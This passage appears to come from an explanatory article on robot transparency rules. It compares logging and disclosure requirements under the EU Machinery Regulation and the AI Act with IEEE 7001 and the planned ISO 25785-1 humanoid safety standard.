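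These records also exist "exclusively" to show that the machine conforms to the Annex, after a reasoned request from a national authority. The section gives the injured woman's family, her lawyer and an independent investigator no right to see them, so the family would need the maker's cooperation or some other legal route to the data. A machine can therefore meet this legal requirement without being transparent to accident investigators in the sense of IEEE 7001.

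Other requirements could help an expert whom the maker or a court allows to inspect the machine. Under section 1.1.9, a machine must be able to identify, at all times and in an easily accessible form, the software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any changes to its software, authorised or not. Together with the five-year log, this information could show which version was running on the night of the accident, something a published program leaves unknown.

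### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, these include AI systems with certain listed uses and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Eide and Holt point out that a robot isn't high-risk simply because it works near people or in healthcare.

The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation that uses the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also supply instructions that let the organisation interpret the system's output and use it properly. When a hospital uses the system, this information goes to the hospital and not directly to the patient. The table compares the three sets of rules on records.

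| | IEEE 7001 draft, level 4 for investigators | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Sensor readings, user commands, motor outputs, decisions and reasons | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | Events that help identify risks and monitor the system |
| Time | No fixed period in the definition of the level | One year | Generally at least six months |
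| Main purpose | Finding out why an accident happened | Showing an authority that the machine conforms | Tracing how the system worked and monitoring it after sale |

Article 50 of the Act also applies to systems that aren't high-risk. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The duty resembles Walsh's "Turing Red Flag", but Walsh's proposal makes no exception for obvious cases. The Article 50 duty wouldn't clearly help a visitor who meets a robot remotely controlled by a person, since his mistake would be to think that no person was involved.

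The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Robot makers should work from the amended text, because the 2024 version gives outdated dates and the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation can both apply to the same machine.

IEEE 7001 has no special standing under either law. EU law gives that standing to *harmonised standards*, which the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI produce at the European Commission's request. If the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IEEE isn't one of those bodies, so an STA doesn't give a maker this presumption. The maker could still include the STA in its technical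 file as evidence that, for instance, operators can understand the robot's announcements, and the authority would decide how much weight to give it.

### The safety standard for humanoids

ISO is also writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to keep balancing to stay upright and may fall over when they lose power, including two-legged and four-legged machines. Franklin said at a humanoid conference, according to ZDNet Korea, that the committee had avoided defining "humanoid" because companies can't agree on how many arms, legs or wheels one should have. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They aim to publish around May 2028.

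It is unclear whether the standard will require any transparency. The report of Franklin's talk concentrates on falls and lost power, and mentions transparency only in how ISO develops its standards. Eide and Holt group the project with ISO's other robot standards, which they describe as covering physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops. They may exaggerate the gap, because they are proposing a scheme to fill it. The finished standard might well require warnings and instructions, since a worker needs to know whether a humanoid will sit down or collapse when he presses the stop button. That would help him predict one action, but it would not be a "why" function.

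The research literature has a similar emphasis. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety. Fewer looked at standards or ethical and social questions.

The planned scope is also limited to industrial robots, so the standard may not apply to a humanoid in a private flat. Franklin said that humanoids fall between the existing standards for industrial and service robots, and that the committee is trying not to duplicate either. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so if the first edition appears in 2028 without transparency requirements, the committee should have another chance to add them by about 2033.
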